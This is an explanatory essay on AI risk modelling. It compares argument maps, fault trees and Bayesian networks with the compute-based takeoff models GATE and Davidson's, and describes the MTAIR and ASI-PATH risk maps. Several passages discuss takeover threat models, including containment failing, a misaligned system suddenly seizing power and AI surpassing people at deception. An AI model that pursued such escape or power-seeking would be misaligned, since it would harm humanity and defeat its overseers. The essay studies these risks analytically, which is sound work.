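# Argument maps and causal risk models alongside compute-based models of AI growth

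## Two ways of modelling where advanced AI leads

A scenario is an account of how the future might unfold, given a set of assumptions that fit together. *Glossary S*, from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, says these assumptions concern driving forces such as technological change and prices, and distinguishes scenarios from predictions and forecasts. Governments now write similar scenarios for artificial intelligence. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), presents five as tools for testing policy. The first is "Slow Burn" and the last is "Take-Off". *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sets out four scenarios that differ in how far AI innovation advances or slows down.

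A scenario about advanced AI has to describe both how fast capability grows and what people and AI systems then do. The second part covers whether developers learn to make powerful systems pursue the intended aims (the alignment problem), whether they release those systems before learning how, and how governments respond.

Modellers have mostly studied how fast AI will advance separately from whether it will lead to catastrophe. A growth model, as the term is used here, derives AI capability, automation and economic output from investment and from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training and running AI systems. GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, is an example. Such a model projects these quantities over time and so gives a takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. It usually has no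 variable for whether anybody still controls the AI systems. A risk network is a diagram whose final nodes are catastrophic or safe outcomes. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew one of the largest. A risk network can give a probability of losing control of AI while containing hardly any dates.

### Four diagrams of one power cut

Several kinds of diagram are called risk models, and they differ in what a line between two boxes means. A hospital at risk of losing its electricity can illustrate the differences.

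An argument map is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which claims bear on which others. The hospital's engineer might write "We are safe from power cuts" at the top. An arrow from "We own a generator" would mark support for that claim, and an arrow from "Nobody has tested the generator since spring" would mark an objection. The map needs no numbers. It helps two people find the claim they disagree about, but it doesn't show how much that claim should change either person's view.

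A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down to the combinations of failures that would cause it. For example, a hospital loses power if the mains fail AND its backup generator fails, and the generator fails if it has no fuel OR its battery is flat. If the mains fail in one year out of ten and the generator fails one time in twenty (invented figures), and these failures are independent, the hospital loses power about once in 200 years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study also used event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as the loss of mains power, and branch forward through each safeguard that might work or fail.

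The hospital calculation is weak because it assumes the failures are unrelated, when a storm that brings down the power line may also flood the basement where the generator stands. A Bayesian network can represent this connection. It is a graph without loops whose nodes are uncertain variables, each with probabilities conditional on its parents, the nodes that point to it. Here "storm" points to "mains fail" and to "generator fails", and each of those has a conditional probability table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. The tables grow quickly as parents are added. A node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. The ban on loops is also a problem, since a good deal of what matters about AI involves feedback. For example, an accident prompts regulation, regulation slows development, and slower development changes the chance of the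 next accident. Jackson and colleagues list both table size and the ban on loops as limits of the method. Modellers can represent feedback by giving each year its own copy of the nodes, but this multiplies the number of tables.

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added. The hospital draws a box for "move the generator to the roof", with an arrow to "generator fails". The box has no probability because someone chooses its value. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined this kind of diagram with a fault tree. Their top event is a superintelligent AI causing a global catastrophe, which happens only if six conditions all hold. Decision boxes, such as review boards for risky research, point into the lower branches. Barrett and Baum gave the model no probabilities, saying that doing so rigorously would take much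 more research.

### Three nodes with invented numbers

The arithmetic of a small Bayesian network fits on a page. This example has three variables: whether takeoff is fast, whether researchers solve alignment in time, and whether a catastrophe follows, which here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. One arrow runs from takeoff to alignment, and another from alignment to catastrophe. All the numbers below are invented.

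Fast takeoff has probability 0.3. Researchers solve alignment in time with probability 0.4 if takeoff is fast, since they have less time, and 0.8 if it is not. Catastrophe has probability 0.02 if they solve it and 0.3 if they do not. The network therefore includes four sequences of events that could end in catastrophe.

| Takeoff | Alignment | Chance of this combination | Chance of catastrophe, given it | Product |
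|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Solved | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0024 |
| Fast | Unsolved | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.0540 |
| Not fast | Solved | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.0112 |
| Not fast | Unsolved | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.0420 |

The last column adds up to 0.1096, so the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. It is 18.8% if takeoff is fast and 7.6% otherwise.

The same table can also be used to reason from effect to cause. Suppose an observer learns only that a catastrophe has happened. The two rows with fast takeoff contribute 0.0564 of the total probability of 0.1096, so the probability of fast takeoff rises from 30% to 0.0564 / 0.1096, or about 51%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a cause is its old probability times the chance of the observed effect given that cause, divided by the overall chance of the effect.

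Of the three nodes, a growth model can supply only takeoff speed. The other tables have to come from elsewhere, usually expert judgement.

### Evidence and causes

The arrows in the example run from causes to effects, but the calculation did not depend on that. Suppose both arrows are reversed, so that catastrophe points to alignment and alignment to takeoff, and the tables are filled in to match. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.1096. The probability that alignment is solved is 0.12 if there is a catastrophe and 0.75 if there is none, and the probability of fast takeoff is 0.18 if alignment is solved and 0.56 if not. Apart from rounding, the reversed network gives every combination of events the same probability as the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that when two variables are related only by way of a third, three arrangements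 of arrows fit the probabilities equally well: a chain in one direction, the same chain in the other, and a fork in which the middle variable causes both of the others. Data on the three variables alone cannot show which arrangement is right, but knowing the order in which things happen often can.

An arrow may mean "is evidence about" or "causes", and a diagram that mixes the two misleads anyone who wants to act on it. A low barometer reading is good evidence of rain. In a thought experiment from *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021), someone sets the barometer to low by hand, and the reading is then no longer evidence about the weather. It is easy to confuse evidence with cause in the same way in risk networks for AI. A modeller may sensibly draw an arrow from "surveyed researchers expect a fast takeoff" to "takeoff is fast" to show evidence. If the arrow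 were read as a cause, it would imply that changing the respondents' minds could slow AI down.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced a notation that distinguishes the two. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y for someone who observes that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, regardless of its usual causes. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a 1990s paper that went online much later, show the difference with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and whether the sprinkler is on, and either one wets the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running may infer that the season is dry and that it is probably not raining, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. To calculate the effect of turning it on, Galles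 and Pearl delete the arrow from season to sprinkler, fix the sprinkler at "on", and leave every other probability table unchanged.

In the three-node network, learning that researchers have solved alignment lowers the chance that takeoff was fast from 30% to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18%, because they succeed more often when takeoff is not fast. An intervention that guaranteed a solution regardless of speed would leave that chance at 30%. The chance of catastrophe is 2% in both cases, because in this network speed affects it only through alignment.

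That agreement disappears if a fast takeoff can also cause catastrophe directly, for instance by leaving governments no time to react. The model then needs an arrow straight from takeoff to catastrophe, and its numbers are again invented. With alignment solved, the probability of catastrophe is 0.05 after a fast takeoff and 0.01 otherwise. With alignment unsolved, it is 0.35 and 0.25. Catastrophe then has a probability of 1.7% if we observe that alignment has been solved, but 2.2% if we intervene to solve it. The second figure is higher because researchers are more likely to succeed unaided when takeoff is slow, and so safer, whereas an intervention would also guarantee a solution when takeoff is fast. The gap is small here but would widen with a stronger direct effect. For this reason, people who judge a policy by how well things go where its goal has already been met will tend to overrate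 it.

Reading the arrows as causes therefore adds a great deal of content to a diagram. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) illustrates this with a three-variable network of the simplest kind, in which each variable has two values. The network allows eighteen different interventions on one or two variables, and writing down their effects without the causal assumption would take thirty further numbers. The added content depends on the modeller having drawn the arrows correctly.

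### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

Somebody who accepts the three nodes and their arrows may still doubt the 0.3 probability of fast takeoff. This is uncertainty about parameters. If the true figure is between 0.1 and 0.5, the total probability of catastrophe is between 8.7% and 13.2%. The probability of catastrophe when alignment is unsolved matters far more, and there is less evidence for it than for any other number in the model. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the total to 4.6%, and changing it to 0.6 raises the total to 20.6%.

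Modellers usually handle many uncertain numbers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, from a distribution that reflects how plausible each value is, and works through the model once to produce one simulated history. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of runs with a given outcome estimates that outcome's probability. In the three-node network, a run would draw a number between 0 and 1 and count takeoff as fast if the number fell below 0.3, then draw again for alignment and again for catastrophe. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,100 would end in catastrophe, give or take about thirty by chance. Simulation is hardly needed for three nodes, since the table gives the exact answer, but it is needed for a growth model with dozens of uncertain inputs and equations that carry each year's result into the next. Risk modellers also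 use simulation. In a framework by Murray and colleagues that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts estimate the probability of each step in an attack, and simulation carries the spread of their estimates through to the expected damage.

The draws are only as reliable as the assumptions about how the inputs are related. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the mild one, researchers fail to solve alignment with probability 0.12, and failure leads to catastrophe with probability 0.1. In the harsh one, these probabilities are 0.52 and 0.5. The averages, 0.32 and 0.3, match the original network, but the probability of catastrophe is now 15% because the two high probabilities occur in the same world. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which they consider rarely justified. They also note that accounting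 for dependence takes more work as parameters are added, since five parameters have ten pairs to consider and ten have forty-five.

Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which variables and arrows belong in the model, and varying the values on the existing nodes will not reveal it. The network with the extra arrow gives the same total probability of catastrophe as the original, 10.96%. But the probability of fast takeoff given a catastrophe is 63% in the new network and 51% in the original, and a policy that reliably prevented fast takeoff would cut the risk to 5.8% in the new network and only to 7.6% in the original. Two modellers could therefore agree on the total risk but disagree about whether slowing down is worthwhile.

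Barrett and Baum include this kind of doubt in their diagram. They list four types of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself, but they could not tell whether any one would be enough or all four were necessary. So they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested computing the model both ways, perhaps with a probability on each. The two versions can give very different results. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing (an invented figure), the safeguards as a whole fail about 6% of the time when any one is enough and about 94% of the time when all four are necessary.

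Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report an emerging consensus that the field should keep several models with different structures and compare them. Agreement between the models can raise confidence in their results, and disagreement helps identify the assumption that matters. Two models may differ widely on expected damage and still rank the possible countermeasures in the same order, which is often enough to make a decision. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that these models can't be checked against past AI catastrophes the way actuaries check flood models against flood records, because no such record exists. Models that share an author's blind spot will also agree with one another, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are right.

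## Compute-based growth models: GATE and the takeoff simulations

Two published models illustrate how researchers calculate takeoff speed and what they have to assume to do so. Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) in March 2025, with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025), and a website where anyone can change the inputs. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) of Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, used an earlier model to estimate how long takeoff would last. Both models assume that AI systems can do more kinds of work as developers train them with more computation and better algorithms.

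GATE has three modules. The first turns investment into compute, the second turns compute into automated work, and the third turns automated work into economic output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

### From investment to effective compute

In GATE, AI investment can go to chips and the factories and data centres behind them, to hardware research, or to software research. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a dollar of chips performs in a year. It starts at 10^18, based on the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Software efficiency, S, is the number of operations using early-2025 methods that one operation is worth at a given point in the simulation, so it starts at 1. Effective compute is the number of operations the world's chips can perform in a year, multiplied by S.

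Research raises H and S according to equations of the same form. For software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

Here R is annual spending on software research, and the constant θ makes growth start at 70% a year. The other two parameters describe diminishing returns. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate by only about a tenth. With the default φ of 0.32, every doubling of S lowers the growth rate by about a fifth. In models like this, which economists call semi-endogenous growth models, progress keeps its pace only while research spending keeps rising. GATE also slows progress as S approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its starting value. The GATE paper calls that ceiling highly speculative.

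Buying chips quickly costs extra because new factories take about two years to start production. On the default settings, adding a tenth to the world's stock in one year costs about a third more than the chips' basic price, and doubling the stock in one year costs ten times the basic price. About 30% of the stock wears out each year. Compute also has a physical limit of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is what chips near their maximum efficiency could perform using 1% of the Earth's annual energy budget.

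A software advance improves every chip already installed, while a hardware advance improves only the chips bought afterwards. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, believed no earlier model had captured this difference and considered it central to how investment behaves.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

Effective compute can go into training new AI systems or into running existing ones. Running a system for longer, for instance by having it generate many answers and pick the best, can partly make up for a smaller training run:

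capability = training compute × ι^(1/m)

The multiplier ι is the extra running compute, and m determines how much of it is needed to replace a given amount of training compute. If the largest training run used 10^30 FLOP and m is 2, using 100 times as much running compute gives the capability of a 10^31 FLOP run. By default ι can reach 100,000, which at the same m adds two and a half orders of magnitude to effective training compute (a factor of about 316).

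GATE then ranks all the tasks that people do for pay from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and calculates the share f that AI can do:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is capability, f₀ is the share of tasks AI can already do, and C₀ is the capability at which that share starts to rise. T is the capability needed to automate every task. The defaults are 10% for f₀, roughly 10^30.5 for C₀ and 10^36.5 for T, so every tenfold increase in capability between C₀ and T adds about 15 percentage points to the share. The default for T comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. Users can set T anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41, and no measurement yet narrows that range much.

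A system capable of a task also needs enough chips to run on. GATE measures the work AI does in "digital workers", the number of people it would take to do the same work. A digital worker on the easiest task needs 10^15 FLOP a year, a figure that comes from early software for reading printed characters. On the hardest task it needs 10^24, about thirty times one estimate for the human brain. If capable enough systems already existed, the 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI at the start of 2025 would supply ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. When the trained system is ten times too small for a task, running it takes a hundred times as much compute.

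### From automated tasks to output and back

Output in GATE depends on physical capital and on a combined measure of labour, to which human and digital workers both contribute. The formula for combining tasks is:

labour = (average over all tasks of xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where xᵢ is the work done on task i. The default ρ is −0.65, and any negative value makes the tasks complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. An economy with unlimited accounting and too few plumbers still has leaking pipes. Economists call the resulting drag on growth the Baumol effect.

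The default settings determine how strong that drag is. If AI supplied unlimited labour on every task it can do, while capital and the number of people stayed fixed, the economy's output would still have a limit. The table gives that limit as a multiple of output with no automation.

| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers move to other tasks | Displaced workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|
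| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

At 100% automation, labour no longer limits output, because people can build more digital workers just as they build more machines. GATE allows only two extreme cases for displaced workers, free movement (the default) or no movement.

In GATE, a single imaginary decision-maker called the social planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides compute between training AI and running it. The planner maximizes the value of a typical household's lifetime consumption, discounting future benefits by 5% a year. By default, the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will unfold. A computer finds the best plan by repeatedly improving on earlier attempts, usually over a 160-year horizon, and GATE reports the first 80 years.

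Suppose this planner spends one extra dollar on chips in a year when purchases already equal a tenth of the existing stock. After supply-chain costs, the dollar buys about 58 cents' worth of chips, enough for about 6 × 10^17 FLOP a year. Their effective compute rises at first because software improves faster than the chips wear out. They can run about 70 digital workers on the hardest task AI can already do. That adds almost nothing to output, since on the default settings AI already provides far more labour on such tasks than people do. Using the chips for training brings a larger return, but it comes later. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and even with the maximum running compute its capability is about 200 times below the point where f starts to rise. Once capability passes that point, AI takes over further tasks, people move to the remaining ones,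 and output rises. The planner spends part of the increase on more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

GATE has two optional add-ons that make investment more cautious. One reflects private firms' tendency to underfund research that benefits others. It makes the planner believe that research spending is worth only a fraction of its true value, one-eighth by default. The planner plans the whole simulation under this belief and never corrects it.

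The other add-on makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user supplies several possible curves for f, which coincide at first and then level off at different heights. As capability grows, the planner discards the curves that no longer fit and revises the plan. One curve must reach 100%, and GATE always treats that one as true. The add-on can therefore show investors hesitating because AI might stall, but it cannot simulate a world where AI does stall. Users have to model that scenario another way, for example by setting T very high.

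### What GATE projects

Epoch AI's launch post for its model, *GATE* (2025), reported that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. During automation, the world economy would grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Even with cautious assumptions about research, the world could gather enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

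Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that on the default settings the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. When they turned on both add-ons and stopped displaced workers from changing tasks, growth was still 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation. By contrast, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu as expecting AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

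The investment figures are the hardest to believe. According to Potlogea and Ho, the best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, over a hundred times the roughly $200 billion in annual compute spending that the model starts with. Making research look less valuable barely changed this. Adding uncertainty about automation lowered the initial figure from 24% of world output to about 15%. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or may be unable to capture most of the benefits, but could not identify the main cause of the gap.

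The growth figures depend on this spending. Growth of 20% a year at 30% automation means the share of automated tasks is rising very quickly, which takes enormous investment in chips. If real investors spend a small fraction of the planner's amount, the economy can pass 30% automation with much slower growth, and the dates shift too.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the projections are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It also warns that the search for the best plan sometimes fails, and advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists. In its impact report, Epoch AI (2025) listed calibration against real-world data among the work still to do.

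### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson asked a narrower question, which was how long after AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks it could automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to replace everyone doing it.

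The calculation starts from two estimates. The first is the training requirement, the compute needed with 2020 algorithms to train a system that can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP. The second is the effective FLOP gap, the extra effective compute needed to get from a system that can do 20% of tasks to one that can do them all. His best guess was four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible to him. GATE also includes this gap, with a default of between five and six orders of magnitude.

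The time to cross the gap depends on how quickly the largest training run grows. Three quantities multiply to give its effective compute:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would first raise the total by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth would later slow to about 0.4, because developers' largest runs would use so much of the world's chip supply that their share could no longer increase. At an average of 0.5, closing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

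The estimate changed at every stage, including when he later replaced this rough calculation with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the simulation on a website.

| Method | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation, human investment only | 8 |
| Simulation, human investment only | 12 |
| Simulation with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
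| Median of Monte Carlo runs | 3 |

The largest change comes from AI speeding up its own development. As the training run grows, AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, which accelerates progress and makes the next run larger still. Davidson assumed that these research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the rest of the economy, so AI may be doing most of them by the time it reaches 20% of cognitive tasks overall.

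In GATE, AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, because the model's research equations take money as their input. Potlogea and Ho point out that raising software efficiency by several orders of magnitude within a year would require the world economy in the model to grow by more than 1,000% that year. Davidson's model can more easily represent a scenario in which AI improves itself rapidly inside a few laboratories, long before ordinary output changes much.

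GATE's planner chooses how much to invest, whereas Davidson entered his own assumptions about how fast investment would rise. His approach avoids a $25 trillion jump in the first year, but it also prevents his model from showing how investors react to new information about what AI will be able to do.

Among the Monte Carlo runs that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff took less than 0.8 years in 10% and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. The median year for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's report, which used the same training requirements. Davidson then adjusted the spread by eye to allow for sudden breakthroughs and for delays in deploying AI. He kept the median takeoff at three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years. He also thought it would take less than a year to go from AI that matches human professionals on all cognitive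 tasks to AI that greatly surpasses them.

Across the Monte Carlo runs, early arrival of advanced AI goes with fast takeoff. If advanced AI takes little compute to train, the gap in training compute between it and earlier, weaker systems cannot be large, and developers still have many unused chips to put into the largest run. But Davidson's full study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, notes that the relationship reverses when the training requirement is fixed. A fast takeoff then means that the earlier systems did little to speed up research, so the final system arrives later. A scenario writer who takes a date from one part of these results and a speed from another can therefore easily produce a combination the model rarely gives.

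### Objections to extrapolating from compute

The case for a compute-based model begins with scaling laws, which are simple formulas that predict a system's performance from the compute, data and parameters used to train it. GATE also cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 8 to 16 months. Its most striking example is a 1976 estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computer vision systems had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the human brain that handles vision. At the pace of improvement in chips, the gap would take about 40 years to close, and impressive computer vision did arrive around 2016. This is a single success picked out afterwards, so it shows that such a forecast can work but not how often it does.

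Critics doubt that one number can stand for everything that makes AI better. The GATE paper concedes part of this. An improvement that copies the abilities of a leading system at a hundredth of the cost raises effective compute a great deal, but it may not extend the range of tasks AI can perform. Some algorithms help much more at large scale than at small scale. Some training steps also have to follow one another, so adding chips doesn't speed them up. The paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. Under GATE's defaults, automating every task would take a training run of around 10^30 physical operations, which is within that range, even with software at its ceiling and running compute at its maximum.

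Neither model counts data as an input. AI systems learn from text, images and records of people at work, and a shortage of these could hold AI back even if chips are plentiful. The GATE paper says that leaving data out could make its automation dates too early, especially for physical work, where collecting examples is expensive. GATE also assumes that software alone can replace people in every task, although physical jobs such as plumbing would require robots.

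The list of tasks in GATE never changes, so people cannot invent new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. Many economists expect people to do this because they have done so before. Golub had a related worry about ρ, which stays the same throughout a simulation. An AI that now does routine work and makes experienced staff more valuable may later supervise or replace those staff. He thought allowing for this could significantly change the model's predictions.

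Golub also questioned GATE's single planner. AI companies compete, and in a market where the winner takes most of the profit they may spend more on research than is good for society. They also don't bear all the harm from political instability or from losing control of weapons. He concluded that slowing AI development might be good for society. GATE's add-on for research cannot represent overspending, because it only ever makes the planner undervalue research. The GATE paper defends the planner as a benchmark that doesn't require guessing how the AI market will work, but acknowledges that the model therefore cannot show how a firm's market power affects its decision to withhold or hurry the release of a new capability.

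Potlogea and Ho reply to critics that complaints about GATE come from both sides. Sceptics say that it ignores robots, market power and the slow spread of new technology through the economy. Other researchers say it is far too conservative because it leaves out AI-run research and progress in fields other than AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that very high confidence for or against explosive growth is hard to justify, and they were reluctant to keep adding obstacles until the model gave the answer they wanted. Their point about overconfidence is reasonable, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out. Most of the sceptics' objections also concern the early stages of automation, for which the model's investment predictions have already been badly wrong.

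### Outputs and missing variables

Between them, the two models produce these quantities, year by year or as single figures.

| Output | GATE | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When AI can do any given share of tasks | When AI could automate 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks; when the world could run, say, 10 billion systems that match human professionals |
| Speed | Years between any two shares, read from the automation curve | Years from 20% to 100%; years from 5% to 20% annual growth |
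| Spending | Division of output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital | Spending on the largest training run |
| Automation | Share of all labour tasks | Share of cognitive tasks, with AI research counted separately |
| Compute | Largest training run; division between training and running; hardware and software efficiency | Largest training run; hardware and software efficiency |
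| Economy | World output, consumption and growth rate | World output and growth rate |

GATE gives no wages, prices or interest rates, because there is no market in it.

Neither model's core equations include variables for whether researchers solve alignment, whether a developer releases a system before knowing it is safe, or how governments react to what AI does. A GATE user can impose a cap on training runs, a tax on chips or a subsidy for research, but events in the simulation cannot trigger these policies.

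Davidson stated that his model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, but not when it will become better than people at deception, or whether it will kill everyone if it is misaligned. He cared about takeoff speed largely because it bears on such questions. A faster takeoff leaves less time for a warning shot (a harmful event short of catastrophe) to prompt a response, and less time to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. It also makes it more likely that one group gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

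Growth figures can also be a poor guide to danger. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its effects appear in the economy, and notes that regulation or caution could hold back the economic effects without slowing the improvement in abilities. In the extreme case it describes, regulation blocks almost all of AI's economic effects, so world output looks ordinary until a misaligned system suddenly takes power from humanity.

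## The MTAIR project's map of AI risk

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) examined whether fast AI progress ends badly, a question the growth models leave out. Its members drew a map that connects hardware, research and competition to several kinds of catastrophe through many disputed claims. Two earlier diagrams had covered some of the same material.

### Two earlier diagrams

Barrett and Baum's 2016 fault tree, ASI-PATH, follows one chain of events in which developers build a "seed AI" that can redesign itself, its successors become far more intelligent than people, and the resulting AI dominates the world and uses its power disastrously. Three of the tree's six conditions concern power: runaway improvement must be possible, someone must start it, and all containment must fail. The other three concern goals and restraint: developers fail to make the AI's goals safe, the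 AI does not arrive at safe goals on its own, and nobody can deter it.

Lower in the tree, Barrett and Baum considered attempts to secure safe goals by mathematical proof, by training the AI while it grows, and by any other method. Each attempt can fail in five ways, including a mistaken theory or a coding error, and each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 boxes. More safety research could change the odds in every box by a different amount, so a modeller would need 30 estimates to quantify the effect of this one policy.

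Timing has opposite effects in different branches of the tree. Barrett and Baum cite an argument that an early seed AI would be easier to contain because it would run on weaker hardware and so take off more slowly. But an early seed AI would also leave researchers less time to learn how to make one safe. The tree models only one outcome, in which superintelligent AI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.

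Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the disagreements among AI alignment researchers, rather than of how a disaster might happen. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a doctoral student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). The boxes contain disputed questions, such as whether today's machine learning methods can reach general human ability. Arrows marked yes, no or defer lead from each question to the scenarios and research programmes that the answer favours. For instance, someone who expects a sudden jump in AI abilities has less reason to rely on trial and error and more reason to want something close to a mathematical proof of safety.

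Such questions are cruxes, meaning that a different answer would change a person's view on something larger. Cottier and Shah left out premises that the AI safety community already shared, and they warned readers to check the reasoning beside each arrow before following it. The diagram had no probabilities. Unlike Barrett and Baum's tree, it had a box for "creeping failure", in which small problems pile up as people come to depend on AI.

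### Who built the map

The MTAIR project aimed to extend Cottier and Shah's diagram and then turn it into a quantitative model. David Manheim began publishing the results in July 2021 as *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a sequence of eight posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. Manheim led the project with Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Cottier joined the team and wrote or co-wrote three of the posts.

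In its first year, when the project was called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", the laboratory funded it and members from elsewhere volunteered. Later money came from the effective altruism movement's Long-Term Future Fund and from a Johns Hopkins institute that studies the reliability of autonomous systems. In June 2022 the team collected its work in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

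The team built the map in Analytica, commercial software for decision models. Each node is a hypothesis or a quantity, and related nodes are grouped into modules that a user can open. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the estimate for the second. Anyone with a Windows computer could view such a model for free, but editing all of it required an expensive licence.

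### Hardware, budgets and beliefs about intelligence

The inputs are on the left of the map and include progress in hardware, progress in AI research, neuroscience, and whether companies or governments race one another. The hardware module calculates how much compute a project could buy each year by dividing the project's budget by the price of compute. The price falls at an uncertain rate until current chip technology runs out of improvements, then at another uncertain rate, with some chance each year that it stops falling.

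The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021 and follows the recent rise in spending for an uncertain number of years. After that it grows at the same rate as world output. If companies race, it climbs to a share of output similar to what technology firms spend on research. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's output, roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project.

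In GATE, income from AI pays for more AI. MTAIR's graph, like any Bayesian network, has no loops, so early AI systems in the model cannot grow the economy that funds later ones. The team acknowledged this gap.

Another input module collects general beliefs about intelligence, partly from analogies such as human evolution. The user judges how hard it is to make a system at about the human level slightly more intelligent, and whether this becomes rapidly harder above that level. The user also judges whether intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level, and whether smarter systems would speed up further progress or still have to wait for things like physical experiments.

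These answers recur throughout the map. Somebody who thinks small improvements are easy will estimate an earlier date for advanced AI, fewer remaining breakthroughs and faster growth afterwards. Because all three estimates depend on the same belief, their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

### Paths to HLMI

MTAIR calls advanced AI high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can, alone or together, do almost all economically important information processing, or quickly learn to do it. The map has several routes to HLMI, including simulated evolution, today's deep learning with ordinary improvements, designs based on cognitive science, and a working software copy of a brain. A route succeeds once its hardware and software are both ready, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds.

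For the hardware, the team used five reference points, or anchors, for the compute that training would take. Four came from Cotra's 2020 report. The human lifetime anchor multiplies 86 billion neurons by the compute each performs in a year and by 18 years, then adds a factor for what evolution has built into a newborn's brain.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons and the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. The team then divided this total by a factor for the shortcuts human engineers could take and multiplied it by a factor for luck. If, hypothetically, only one in a thousand Earth-like planets with jellyfish later produced a technological species, the luck factor could be as high as a thousand.

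This module can represent opposed views about deep learning through different settings. An optimist puts most of the weight on the lifetime anchor, while a sceptic can choose a huge luck factor or assume that very few training environments push a system towards general intelligence.

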